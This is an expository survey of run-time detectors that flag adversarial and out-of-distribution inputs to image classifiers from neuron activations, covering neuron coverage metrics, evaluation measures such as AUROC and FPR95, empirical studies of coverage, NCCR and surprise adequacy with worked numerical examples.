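# Detecting adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs from neural-network activation coverage

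## Activations, coverage and what a run-time detector must do

Activation-based detection checks a neural network while it runs. As it processes an input, the network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Engineers can record the activations for the training data and compare those of each new input with the record. If a new input produces activations that the training data rarely or never produced, the system flags it before anyone relies on the network's answer. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, though some has moved on to language models.

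Such a check is needed because a network in use has no ground truth to compare its answers with. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) makes this point about a car's camera system and lists four indirect checks: a second sensor, domain knowledge such as the laws of physics, consistency over time, and the network's own decision process. Activation-based methods use the last of these. They also have to be quick enough to give a warning while the car still has room to brake.

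### Neurons, activations and traces

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one score per class, such as "bird" or "truck". Between the pixels and the scores are layers of small computing units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. The output is the neuron's activation. A common choice of function is ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, if the incoming numbers are 2 and 1, the weights are 0.5 and −0.3, and the constant is 0.1, the sum is 0.8 and so is the activation. The weights are set during training and then stay fixed, so only the activations change from picture to picture.

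An activation trace is the ordered list of activations that one input produces in a chosen set of neurons. The term comes from *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018). With 100 chosen neurons, the trace is a list of 100 numbers, or a point in 100-dimensional space. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has about 94,000 neurons, but detectors typically read only those in the last layer before the class scores.

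Earlier layers are also awkward because many of them are convolutional, meaning that they apply the same weights at every position in the image. Moving a cat a few pixels to the left therefore changes which individual activations are high. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by summarising each group of neurons that share weights, recording the fraction of positions where the group is active and its lowest and highest values.

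### From lines of code to neurons

The idea of coverage comes from ordinary software testing. A bug stays hidden if no test runs the line of code that contains it, so testers measure the share of lines that their test suite runs. Some safety standards require that share to be 100%.

For a neural network this count is nearly worthless, because the same code runs whatever the picture shows. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, demonstrated this on fifteen networks. Ten randomly picked inputs were enough to run every line of code in all of them. The same ten inputs never activated more than 34% of the neurons, and on three large ImageNet classifiers they activated 1.5% or less. Pei and colleagues therefore proposed counting neurons in place of lines. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one input in a set pushes above a fixed threshold *t*:

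NC = (number of neurons with activation above *t* for some input) / (number of neurons)

Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold *t*. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) reports coverage for the standard test images on ResNet20, a 20-layer classifier. Coverage was 100% at *t* = 0, 99% at *t* = 0.5 and 14% at *t* = 0.75.

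Neuron coverage also ignores what is normal for each neuron. An activation of 3 may be routine in one neuron and unheard of in its neighbour. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, addressed this by running the training data through the network and noting the lowest and highest activation of every neuron. They then defined three measures on those ranges:

- k-multisection coverage cuts each neuron's training range into *k* equal bins and gives the share of all bins that the inputs hit. Ma and colleagues used 1,000 and 10,000 bins.
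- Boundary coverage looks outside the range. Each neuron has two outer regions, one below its training minimum and one above its maximum, and the measure is the share of these regions that the inputs reach.
- Strong activation coverage is the same count restricted to the upper regions.

An invented network of four ReLU neurons shows how the four measures behave on a test set of two inputs.

| Neuron | Range in training | Input 1 | Input 2 |
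| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 to 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| B | 0 to 8 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| C | 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| D | 0 to 2 | 0.7 | 2.6 |

With a threshold of 1, the two inputs together activate B, C and D, so neuron coverage is 3/4, or 75%. (With a threshold of 0 it would be 100%, and with a threshold of 3 it would be 50%.) For k-multisection coverage with *k* = 4, there are 16 bins. The inputs hit two of A's bins and one each of B's, C's and D's, so coverage is 5/16, or 31%. On input 2, B and D rise above their ranges and C falls below its range, so boundary coverage is 3/8, or 38%, and strong activation coverage is 2/4, or 50%. Boundary coverage could never reach 100% here, because a ReLU neuron whose training minimum is 0 cannot output a lower value.

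All of these measure a *set* of inputs, so they are poorly suited to run-time detection, which must judge one input at a time. Input 1 is ordinary in every neuron and input 2 is out of range in three of the four, yet each alone has a neuron coverage of exactly 50%. Boundary coverage separates them, but it doesn't record how far out of range an activation is. No count would change if B's activation were 900 instead of 9. Kim and colleagues objected to the coverage counts of the time for this reason and proposed replacing them with a graded score, surprise adequacy.

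Many testers have nonetheless adopted coverage. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers on it published from 2017 onwards. Testers assume that inputs with more coverage expose more errors, but experiments are needed to show whether coverage counts track faults.

### Inputs that call for a flag

Most of the research concerns two kinds of input, adversarial and out-of-distribution. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the model get it wrong. One of the simplest ways to create one, the fast gradient sign method, works out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the network's error, then shifts every pixel slightly in that direction. A person may not notice the difference. Adversarial examples can also be physical. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*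 (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of black lines painted on a road so that a car's network takes them for lane markings.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source than the training data, with no attacker involved. For example, an image of a car is OOD for a classifier of animals. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a standard benchmark for OOD detection, formally defines a distribution as OOD if nearly all of its probability lies where the training distribution has almost none.

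Researchers further divide OOD inputs by difficulty. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes and birds. For a classifier trained on it, Zhang and colleagues count CIFAR-100 as near-OOD because it contains similar photographs of other objects. They count handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery as far-OOD. The earlier version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), described near-OOD data as differing from the training data only in meaning, and far-OOD data as visibly differing in style as well.

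What counts as "near" is clear enough for ten classes, but it is hard to say for ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes are so varied. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues grouped the datasets by how badly existing detectors did on them, so a low score on near-OOD data is partly a result of the grouping. The treatment of damaged images is also a matter of convention. The benchmark counts a blurred photo of a dog as in-distribution because it still shows a dog, even though blur may well cause errors.

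A classifier's own confidence often doesn't reveal adversarial and OOD inputs, because of how the last step of the computation works. To turn class scores into probabilities, most classifiers use the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. This turns small leads in score into large differences in probability. With ten classes, a score that is 3 points ahead of nine equal rivals gets a probability of 69%, and a lead of 5 points gets 94%. The probabilities must also add up to 100% across the known classes, so softmax can't assign any probability to "none of these". An adversarial attack exploits this by raising the score of a wrong class or lowering the score of the right one until the wrong class has a big enough lead. An OOD input can produce such a lead by accident.

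Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. Cheng and colleagues showed 10,000 pictures of clothing to a digit classifier, which labelled about 4,000 of them as a digit with a probability of at least 95%.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also found, however, that confidence tends to be lower on OOD inputs than on correctly classified ones, even where it is high in absolute terms. Flagging the inputs with the lowest confidence worked fairly well in their tests, so activation-based methods have a baseline to beat that needs little computation.

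### Scores, thresholds and error rates

In this literature, a detector computes a score for each input and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. Here, a higher score means a more abnormal input. Raising the threshold makes the detector miss abnormal inputs more often, and lowering it causes more false alarms, so a detector has no single accuracy, and researchers mostly report two numbers.

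AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random abnormal input gets a higher score than a random normal one. It doesn't require choosing a threshold. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect detector gets 100%. FPR95 is the false-positive rate at the threshold where the true-positive rate is 95%, and lower is better.

Suppose a detector gives these scores to 20 normal and 20 abnormal inputs:

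- normal: ten inputs score 1, nine score 4, one scores 6
- abnormal: one input scores 2, one scores 3, eighteen score 9

There are 400 ways to pair an abnormal input with a normal one. The eighteen high-scoring abnormal inputs each score above all 20 normal inputs, which gives 360 pairs. The other two each score above only the ten normal inputs that score 1, which adds 20. AUROC is therefore 380/400, or 95%. To catch 95% of the abnormal inputs, or 19 of the 20, the detector must flag at least one of those other two, so the threshold has to drop to 3. At that threshold it also flags ten of the 20 normal inputs, so FPR95 is 50% despite the high AUROC.

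Papers differ on which class they call "positive", and the choice changes FPR95. Zhang and colleagues treat the abnormal inputs as positive, as in the calculation above, and so does *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021). Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, treat the normal inputs as positive. They set the threshold to accept 95% of normal inputs, so a false positive is an abnormal input that is accepted. In the invented example, accepting 19 of the 20 normal inputs means accepting every score up to 4. This also accepts two abnormal inputs, so FPR95 is 10%, compared with 50% under the first convention. AUROC is the same under both conventions, as Hendrycks and Gimpel note (95% in this example), so it is safer to compare across papers. A practical advantage of the second convention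 is that an engineer can set the threshold from normal data alone, without guessing what the abnormal inputs will look like.

Neither number depends on how rare abnormal inputs are. If one input in 1,000 is abnormal and the detector flags 10% of the normal ones, it will raise about 100 false alarms for each abnormal input, even if its AUROC is high.

### The hypothesis behind the methods

Activation-based detectors differ in what they record and how they score it, but they rest on the same hypothesis that unfamiliar internal states signal unreliable outputs. Yahiaoui and colleagues describe normal inputs as concentrated in a typical region of activation space, and OOD inputs as tending to fall farther from it. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Activation Coverage*, explain the hypothesis in terms borrowed from software testing. If the training data rarely put a neuron into some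 state, that state has hardly been tested, and an error there is more likely to have gone unnoticed.

This is plausible, but it combines two claims that can fail separately. The first is that unusual inputs produce unusual activations. This can fail because a network that responds only to wheels and windows may process a picture of a toy car exactly as it would a real one, and because an attacker who knows the detector can try to keep the activations ordinary. The second claim is that unusual activations go with wrong answers. Ferreira and colleagues stress that not all OOD data are dangerous and not all in-distribution data are safe. By their 2024 figures, the best ImageNet classifier got about 9% of ordinary test images wrong, and those images need not look unfamiliar. They would rather judge a monitor by whether it catches wrong predictions than by whether it recognises OOD data.

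Studies test the hypothesis in several ways. Some check whether coverage counts change when abnormal inputs are added to a test set. Others test whether a detector can identify adversarial examples, ordinary inputs that the network gets wrong, images from other datasets, or prompts designed to bypass a language model's safety training. "Abnormal" means something different in each kind of test, so an AUROC of 95% in one does not predict the result in another.

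## Studies of whether coverage counts respond to abnormal inputs

If abnormal inputs put a network into unfamiliar states, adding them to a test set should raise the set's coverage. Kim and colleagues tested this in 2018 as part of their work on surprise adequacy. They ran the 10,000 ordinary test images of CIFAR-10 through a 12-layer classifier, then added adversarial images in batches of 1,000, measuring coverage after each batch. Each batch came from a different attack.

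The first of the five attacks was the fast gradient sign method. The second and third were variants A and B of the basic iterative method, which repeats the fast gradient sign step many times at a smaller size. By the usual convention, variant A stops as soon as the network misclassifies the image, while variant B keeps going. The fourth attack, JSMA, changes a few pixels heavily, and the fifth, Carlini-Wagner, searches for the smallest change to the image that changes the network's answer.

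| Test set | Neuron coverage | k-multisection coverage (*k* = 1,000) | Boundary coverage | Strong activation coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 ordinary images | 26.15% | 28.77% | 6.56% | 12.58% |
| + fast gradient sign | 26.28% | 29.30% | 7.26% | 13.71% |
| + basic iterative, variant A | 26.28% | 29.51% | 7.30% | 13.80% |
| + basic iterative, variant B | 26.28% | 34.09% | 23.96% | 47.11% |
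| + JSMA | 26.33% | 34.31% | 24.01% | 47.20% |
| + Carlini-Wagner | 27.01% | 34.41% | 24.84% | 47.70% |

All 5,000 adversarial images together raised neuron coverage by less than one percentage point, or about 19 of the network's roughly 2,200 neurons. Strong activation coverage, which counts neurons that exceed their training maximum, nearly quadrupled, but variant B of the basic iterative method accounted for 33 points of the 35-point increase. This is probably because variant B pushes activations far beyond what it takes to fool the network. The size of the test set can't explain the jump, because every batch had 1,000 images.

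The Carlini-Wagner images also fool the network, but they added only half a point of coverage. They came last, so earlier batches may already have reached the same regions. The order doesn't explain why the first two batches also added little. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern on handwritten digits, where variant B raised strong activation coverage from 19% to 53% and Carlini-Wagner added nothing.

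### Why a count over a set makes a poor score for one input

A count that responds well to a set of 1,000 abnormal images may be useless for judging a single image. Kim and colleagues pointed out that in k-multisection coverage, a single input can fill at most one of a neuron's *k* bins, since each neuron outputs one number. The input's coverage is therefore at most 1/*k*, and every input that stays within the training ranges scores exactly 1/*k*.

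An input's score changes only when neurons leave their ranges, which lowers it. Suppose a network has 2,000 neurons and *k* is 1,000, which makes 2 million bins. An ordinary photo fills 2,000 of them, for a coverage of 0.1%. A photo that sends 100 neurons out of range fills 1,900, or 0.095%. The count is therefore lower for the abnormal input, the one a detector should flag. As with boundary coverage, how far the neurons overshoot doesn't affect the count.

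One could instead flag an input if it adds to the coverage of all earlier inputs, but then the result depends on what those inputs were. The first image with an odd glare might fill new bins and be flagged, while an identical second image would fill none and pass. This suits a tester who wants to avoid duplicates, but not a run-time monitor, which has to flag both images.

Another problem is that neuron coverage varies with the class of the input. Pu, Song and Wang (2025), in *NCCR*, recorded the activations of three small classifiers on 1,000 digit images. Images of the same digit activated similar sets of neurons, and these sets differed visibly between digits. A high count for one image may therefore reflect only which digit it shows.

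### Comparing test sets of equal size

Another problem with the accumulation experiment is that adding almost anything to a test set can raise its coverage. *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) reports the missing control. The original test set of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images had a k-multisection coverage of 58.53% on a 20-layer network. Adding 5,000 Carlini-Wagner images raised this to 63.83%, while adding 5,000 more ordinary photographs instead raised it slightly more, to 64.50%.

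In their main study, Chen and colleagues therefore held the size of the test set fixed and varied the proportion of adversarial inputs. The study covered nine pairs of networks and datasets, including ImageNet classifiers, networks that steer cars and a speech recogniser. For each network and attack, they built 500 test sets with random proportions of adversarial inputs and computed the Spearman rank correlation between that proportion and coverage. This correlation is 1 if coverage always rises with the proportion, −1 if it always falls, and near 0 if there is no consistent trend. They counted anything below 0.4 as weak.

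Across the 29 combinations of network and attack with 1,000 inputs per set, the correlation for k-multisection coverage reached 0.4 in one and was negative in 13. Strong activation coverage was the best of the five neuron counts, but its correlation reached 0.4 in only five combinations and was not significant in 12.

The results also depended heavily on the attack. On the 20-layer network, the correlation for strong activation coverage was 0.72 under the fast gradient sign method, 0.14 under Carlini-Wagner and 0.06 under JSMA. According to Chen and colleagues, the gap arises because the fast gradient sign method isn't designed to keep its changes small, so its images differ more from ordinary ones. On one steering network, strong activation coverage rose with the proportion of images that had parts blocked out (correlation 0.53) but fell with the proportion that had altered lighting (−0.65).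 An alarm triggered by high coverage would therefore be less likely to go off as the proportion with altered lighting increased.

A more elaborate kind of count did no better. *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2019) adapted a rule from conventional software testing that requires testers to show that each condition in a program can affect the decision it feeds into. One of the paper's four criteria, sign-sign coverage, counts the pairs of neurons in adjacent layers for which a change of sign in the first has, on its own, changed the sign of the second. It is so slow to compute that Chen and colleagues tried it only in a side experiment, with one network, one attack and 200 test sets of 1,000 inputs. The result for this single combination was clear, with a correlation of −0.54, meaning that sets with more adversarial images tended to have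 *lower* coverage.

Chen and colleagues also built test sets from natural inputs alone and measured how coverage correlated with the network's error rate. None of the 61 correlations reached 0.4, and 45 were not significant. This test is limited because most of the networks made few natural errors, so there was little variation in error rates between sets for coverage to correlate with.

In *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022) measured neuron coverage in a network that draws boxes around people in crowds. They used 4,370 clean test images, an adversarial version of each, and an equally large set of corrupted images. At a threshold of 0.25, coverage was 64.8% on the clean images, 69.3% on the adversarial ones and 63.7% on the corrupted ones. The corrupted images had the lowest coverage even though the network performed worst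 on them, with an average precision of 25%, compared with 29% on the adversarial images and 43% on the clean ones.

### Why the analogy with code coverage breaks down

Code coverage is useful in software testing because inputs that run the same code tend to fail or succeed together, so one test indicates how other inputs that run that code will probably behave. Li, Cao and colleagues (2019) note in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* that a neural network has no obvious counterpart to a program branch that would group inputs in this way. Two images can put a neuron's activation in the same bin even though the network gets one right and the other wrong.

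Members of the same group had already made this point in a short paper, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019). In their preliminary experiments, adversarial examples appeared throughout the finely divided space that coverage criteria define, while natural images were very sparse in it. Pavlitskaya and colleagues summarise the resulting objection by saying that the bins are too coarse to separate adversarial images from normal ones, but too fine for natural errors, which are rare and scattered among an enormous number of bins. The 2019 experiments also showed no correlation between the number of misclassified natural images in a test set and its coverage.

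The short paper argues that coverage-guided tools also searched for adversarial examples, and that this search, rather than the coverage guidance, probably explains why they had found so many errors.

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues deliberately raised neuron coverage, which standard attacks hardly change. They modified two attacks by adding a term that rewards spreading activation more evenly over a layer, which activated neurons that had been inactive. They varied the term's strength, the layers it applied to and other settings to generate 2,095 test suites for eight networks, with over 200,000 images in all.

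Higher neuron coverage correlated strongly with more successful attacks in only two of 64 sets of results, and the correlation was negative in 33. Raising coverage also tended to make the images look less natural, and it often skewed the network's predictions towards particular classes, because some classes already have higher neuron coverage.

These experiments test whether seeking higher coverage leads to errors, not whether errors come with high coverage. They still matter for detection, because an image can activate many extra neurons without being misclassified, and a detector that flags high neuron coverage would raise false alarms on such images.

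Pavlitskaya and colleagues found a similar lack of benefit when they used coverage to choose training images. They collected altered images on which the person detector did much worse and retrained it on them. In some runs, they kept only the images that had also raised coverage. The average relative improvement on adversarial images was 63% for natural alterations and 67% for adversarial ones without this condition, and 60% and 64% with it.

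### A layer-wise criterion and the defence of coverage

One response to such results was to build a better measure. In 2023 Yuan and colleagues introduced Neural Coverage (NLC), which uses neither thresholds nor bins. It measures how widely the activations of a layer vary over a test set, and how they vary together. For a layer with *m* neurons, the formula is

NLC of the layer = (1/*m*²) × (sum of |cov(*i*, *j*)| over all pairs of neurons *i* and *j*)

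where cov(*i*, *j*) is the covariance of the two neurons' activations, which for a neuron paired with itself is simply its variance. The NLC of the network is the sum over its layers.

Yuan and colleagues argued that NLC also tracks errors better than the older counts. They expected a good measure to be higher for sets of successful adversarial examples than for the ordinary test set, and many of the older counts were. They then took 1,000 test images and added adversarial perturbations that left the network's predictions unchanged. They expected these images to have lower coverage than the 10,000 ordinary test images, because there were fewer of them and they caused no new errors. Only NLC was lower for the perturbed images. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the older counts respond to the perturbation itself, whether or not it causes an error.

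In January 2026, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues published a detailed critique, *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*. (Two of the five, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had also devised surprise adequacy.) Their first complaint is that NLC can fall when testers add inputs. If a neuron outputs 10 and −10 on two inputs, its variance is 100. Adding two inputs with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, even though the larger test suite exercises the neuron more thoroughly.

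Yuan and colleagues had dealt with this by ignoring any input that doesn't increase the score, but that makes the result depend on the order of the inputs. In the example, the score ends at 62.5 if the two small outputs come first and at 100 if they come last. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times and found that the highest and lowest scores differed by up to 4% on CIFAR-10 and up to 10% on ImageNet. They also found that the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total, although the measure is meant to cover every layer.

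They argue more broadly that a test set's coverage is distinct from its power to reveal faults. In ordinary software, a single test that triggers a bug runs less code than a full suite of passing tests. Likewise, a set of only adversarial images may expose many errors while leaving most normal behaviour untested, so there is no reason to expect its coverage to be high.

They also offered a counterexample to Yuan and colleagues' ranking. They made 101 faulty versions of a CIFAR-10 network and counted how many each test set exposed. The ordinary test images exposed 44 and the harmlessly perturbed ones 46. This difference is too small to show that the perturbed images are better tests, but it casts doubt on the ranking's assumption that they must be worse.

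The best defence of the older counts is that they cannot fall as inputs are added, don't depend on the order of the inputs, and have a maximum, so testers can use them to decide when to stop. If they are meant to measure how complete a test suite is, a poor correlation with adversarial examples is not a serious flaw. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against generating tests just to increase neuron coverage, but they don't call it useless. Yuan and colleagues anticipated the complaint that NLC has no maximum. They think coverage of a neural network isn't comparable to coverage of a program, and that developers should push NLC as high as they can.

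None of this helps a detector, however, because a detector needs unusual internal states to accompany tampering or wrong answers, and the defence drops that requirement. Whether a detector should flag the harmlessly perturbed images depends on its purpose. Flagging them is correct if the goal is to catch tampering, but a false alarm if the goal is to catch errors.

### Measuring change in a single input

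Pu and colleagues use "coverage" in a different sense. Their neuron coverage change rate (NCCR) needs only one input and measures how much the outputs of selected neurons change when a little random noise is added to it. They reason that an attack usually moves an image just far enough to cross into another class, which leaves it near the boundary between classes, where a small disturbance should have a larger effect.

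On CIFAR-10, adversarial images changed more on average than clean ones. But when Pu and colleagues reduced the change to a single distance, some clean images changed more than some adversarial ones. So they kept the changes as a list of numbers and trained a small classifier, with 1,792 parameters, to tell the two groups apart. NCCR is therefore a supervised detector, and someone has to generate adversarial examples to train it.

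Trained only on examples from the fast gradient sign method, the detector had a reported AUROC of 99.7% on that attack and 99.9% on Carlini-Wagner for one CIFAR-10 network. On ImageNet it scored 98.1% and 99.7%, so it can detect an attack it wasn't trained on. It does less well on JSMA, scoring 89.3% on the same CIFAR-10 network and 93.4% on ImageNet. An older method, which measures how easily an input can be attacked, scored 98.9% and 99.6% on JSMA. Pu and colleagues attribute their detector's weaker JSMA results to the noise, which spreads over the whole image, whereas JSMA alters only a few pixels.

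NCCR's advantage over older methods also depends on the network. On the first CIFAR-10 network, the best older method scored 90% on the fast gradient sign method. On a second network it scored 99.8%, which left almost no room for improvement. NCCR's score on Carlini-Wagner also fell to 95.3% on that network, below the older method's 99.9%.

Abnormal inputs are not always fragile. Pu and colleagues also studied backdoors, which an attacker plants during training so that a small mark on an image triggers a chosen answer. When the mark was a white square, marked images changed less than clean ones under slight noise, and changed more only when the noise was strong enough to destroy the picture.

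Pu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how a detector works have beaten earlier detectors of this general kind, but they don't test NCCR against such an attacker. They say NCCR needs little computation, but they leave a comparison of running times to future work.

### Consequences for run-time detection

The weak results for coverage over whole sets don't rule out detecting single inputs. Chen and colleagues studied surprise coverage, which divides the range of surprise scores (such as LSA and DSA) into bins and counts how many a test set fills. On one CIFAR-10 network, many adversarial images had higher surprise scores than natural ones, but their scores were so close together that they filled only a few bins and barely affected surprise coverage. A threshold on the individual scores could have flagged many of those images. On an ImageNet network, adversarial and natural images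 had similar scores, so a threshold would have failed too.

A large rise in coverage is equally hard to interpret. One extreme image is enough for a neuron to count towards strong activation coverage, so the jump from 14% to 47% in the experiment by Kim and colleagues could come from all 1,000 images or from a few extreme ones. If it came from a few, a detector based on this measure could miss nearly all the abnormal images. Testing this requires scoring each image separately and reporting how many abnormal images the detector catches and how many normal ones it flags.

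The studies also cover a narrow range of abnormal inputs. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues observe that research on coverage has looked mainly at adversarial examples and rarely at other inputs that networks get wrong. The larger experiments used inputs from the network's own dataset, either unchanged or deliberately altered. They did not include pictures of unfamiliar objects, so they provide no direct evidence on whether coverage responds to OOD inputs.

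## How surprise adequacy scores an input

Surprise adequacy scores each input by how far its activation trace departs from those of the training data. Kim and colleagues introduced it in 2018 as SADL (Surprise Adequacy for Deep Learning Systems) to help testers choose inputs. A test image is of little use until someone has labelled it, and labelling is expensive, so testers want to label images that are likely to expose errors. Guo and colleagues describe reducing labelling costs as one of the two main uses of coverage in testing, along with generating new inputs.

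Kim and colleagues reasoned that images much like the training data seldom reveal anything new, while extremely unusual ones may be irrelevant, such as a traffic sign shown to an animal classifier. A good test set should therefore range from familiar inputs to quite surprising ones, up to some limit. To test this, they sorted altered images into four widening ranges of surprise, retrained their networks on 100 images from one range at a time, and measured performance on all the altered images. The widest range worked best in 13 of 23 comparisons, so variety helped fairly often but not reliably.

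Kim and colleagues used detection only to check whether the score measures surprise. If it does, adversarial examples should score higher than ordinary images. To test this, they trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to separate 1,000 ordinary images from 1,000 adversarial ones by their scores. With a single score as input, such a classifier does little more than pick a threshold, so the check amounted to building a detector.

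### From training traces to a score

For a classifier, the procedure has four steps:

1. Choose which neurons to read, usually those of one layer.
2. Run every training input through the finished network and store its trace, along with the class that the network assigned to it.
3. Run the new input and note its trace and predicted class.
4. Compare the new trace with the stored traces of that class.

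The first two steps happen once, before the network goes into use. The comparison uses the predicted class because the true class is unknown at run time. Comparing against only one class also makes the method more sensitive. Suppose an attacker alters a photo of a cat so that the network labels it "truck". The photo's trace may still resemble those of many cats, so it would look ordinary compared with all the training data but unusual compared with the trucks.

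Kim and colleagues proposed two ways to make the comparison, one based on likelihood (LSA) and one on distance (DSA).

### Likelihood-based surprise adequacy

LSA measures how densely the stored traces crowd around the new one. It uses kernel density estimation, which works like a smoothed histogram. The method places a bell-shaped bump on every stored trace and averages the heights of all the bumps at the position of the new trace:

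f(x) = (1/*n*) × (sum of K(a(x) − a(xᵢ)) over the *n* stored traces)

LSA(x) = −log f(x)

Here a(x) is the trace of the new input, a(xᵢ) is the trace of a training input, and K gives the height of a bump at a given displacement from its centre. The minus sign makes the score rise as the density falls.

Kim and colleagues took this idea from a detector of adversarial examples in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017). Feinman and colleagues reasoned that an attack pushes an image out of the region where its true class normally lies, but usually not all the way into the normal region of the wrong class. They attacked a few digit images with the basic iterative method and tracked each image's density at every step. The density among traces of the original class fell, while the density among traces of the wrong class rose. The two usually crossed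 near the step where the network changed its answer.

Feinman and colleagues' detector estimated the density of the predicted class's traces in the last layer before the class scores, and flagged inputs whose negative log density was high. This score is essentially the same as LSA. They acknowledged that it may miss an adversarial image whose trace is very close to those of the wrong class, so they also ran each image 50 times with random neurons switched off and measured how much the output varied.

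LSA depends on the width of the bumps, called the bandwidth. Suppose a layer has one neuron and the stored activations are 1, 2 and 3. The table shows the LSA of three new activations at different bandwidths, using natural logarithms.

| Bandwidth | New activation 2 | New activation 2.5 | New activation 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.41 | 2.84 | 112.9 |
| 1 | 1.22 | 1.28 | 6.49 |
| 10 | 3.22 | 3.23 | 3.30 |

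A bandwidth of 1 sensibly makes 2 and 2.5 look about equally ordinary and 6 look clearly unusual. At a bandwidth of 0.2, the bumps hardly overlap, so 2.5 looks surprising only because it falls in a gap between two stored values. At a bandwidth of 10, the bumps are so wide that 6 looks almost as ordinary as 2.

Scores can also be negative, because a density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1. With a bandwidth of 0.1, an activation of 2 would score −0.29. An LSA value is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other values from the same network and layer.

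Feinman and colleagues chose the bandwidth that best fitted the training data. Kim and colleagues used Scott's rule, which multiplies the spread of the data by *n* to the power of −1/(*d* + 4), where *n* is the number of stored traces and *d* is the number of neurons. With 5,000 traces and one neuron, each bump is 18% as wide as the data. With 128 neurons it is 94% as wide, so the estimate smooths over most of the detail inside a class. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, found that bandwidth affects how well LSA detects abnormal inputs and how much the result varies between retrained copies of a network.

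Kim and colleagues computed LSA from one layer at a time, because the calculation loses too much numerical precision when it includes every neuron. Feinman and colleagues chose the last hidden layer because deeper layers tend to arrange the classes more simply. Kim and colleagues left open which layer was best and tested each one separately.

The density formula effectively divides by the spread of a neuron's outputs, so a neuron that gives nearly the same output for every training input causes problems. Kim and colleagues therefore dropped neurons whose variance over the training data was below 0.00001. The right cut-off depends on the scale of the activations. *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Deep Learning System Testing* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2023) applied several cut-offs to a layer of 128 neurons in a CIFAR-10 network. A cut-off of 0.00001 removed one neuron, 0.001 removed 57 and 0.01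 removed all 128.

Dropping these neurons makes sense for describing the training data, since they barely vary there, but it weakens detection. If a neuron that was inactive throughout training fires on a new input, that is strong evidence of an unfamiliar state, but LSA misses it because the neuron has been dropped.

The calculation can still fail after this clean-up. *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) describes software that makes small numerical corrections to prevent this and returns a surprise of 0 in the rare cases where they don't work. That does little harm when ranking test images, but a run-time monitor would probably accept such an input as ordinary.

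### Distance-based surprise adequacy

DSA uses individual stored traces in place of a density. It needs two distances:

- dist_a is the distance from the new trace to the nearest stored trace of the predicted class.
- dist_b is the distance from *that stored trace* to the nearest stored trace of any other class.

DSA(x) = dist_a / dist_b

Dividing by dist_b measures the first distance relative to the distance between classes. A first distance of 1 is small if the classes are 100 apart, but large if they are 2 apart.

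Suppose a layer has two neurons and the training data produced three traces, two in class 1 at (0, 0) and (1, 0), and one in class 2 at (4, 0). The network assigns four new inputs to class 1. All four are closest to the trace at (1, 0), which is 3 away from the class 2 trace, so dist_b is 3 for each input.

| New trace | dist_a | dist_b | DSA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| (2.5, 0) | 1.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
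| (1, 6) | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| (0.9, 0) | 0.1 | 3 | 0.03 |

The trace at (1, 6) is far from all the training data and scores highest. The trace at (2.5, 0) scores only 0.5, even though it lies exactly halfway between the two classes, where the network's answer is least certain.

The denominator also makes a trace more surprising if it lies on the side of its class nearest another class. A trace at (0, 2) is 2 away from its nearest neighbour at (0, 0), and that neighbour is 4 away from class 2, so the trace scores 2/4 = 0.5. A trace at (1, 2) is also 2 away from its nearest neighbour but scores 0.67, because that neighbour is closer to class 2.

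Suppose the input at (0.9, 0) belongs to class 2 but the network has classified it as class 1. Its DSA is still 0.03, the lowest in the table, because the score ignores the true class and the trace is not unusual for class 1. Surprise adequacy in general misses wrong answers whose traces resemble the training traces of the predicted class. LSA misses them too, since the density around such traces is high. Recording more training data can't fix this, because the extra traces would make the region look even more familiar.

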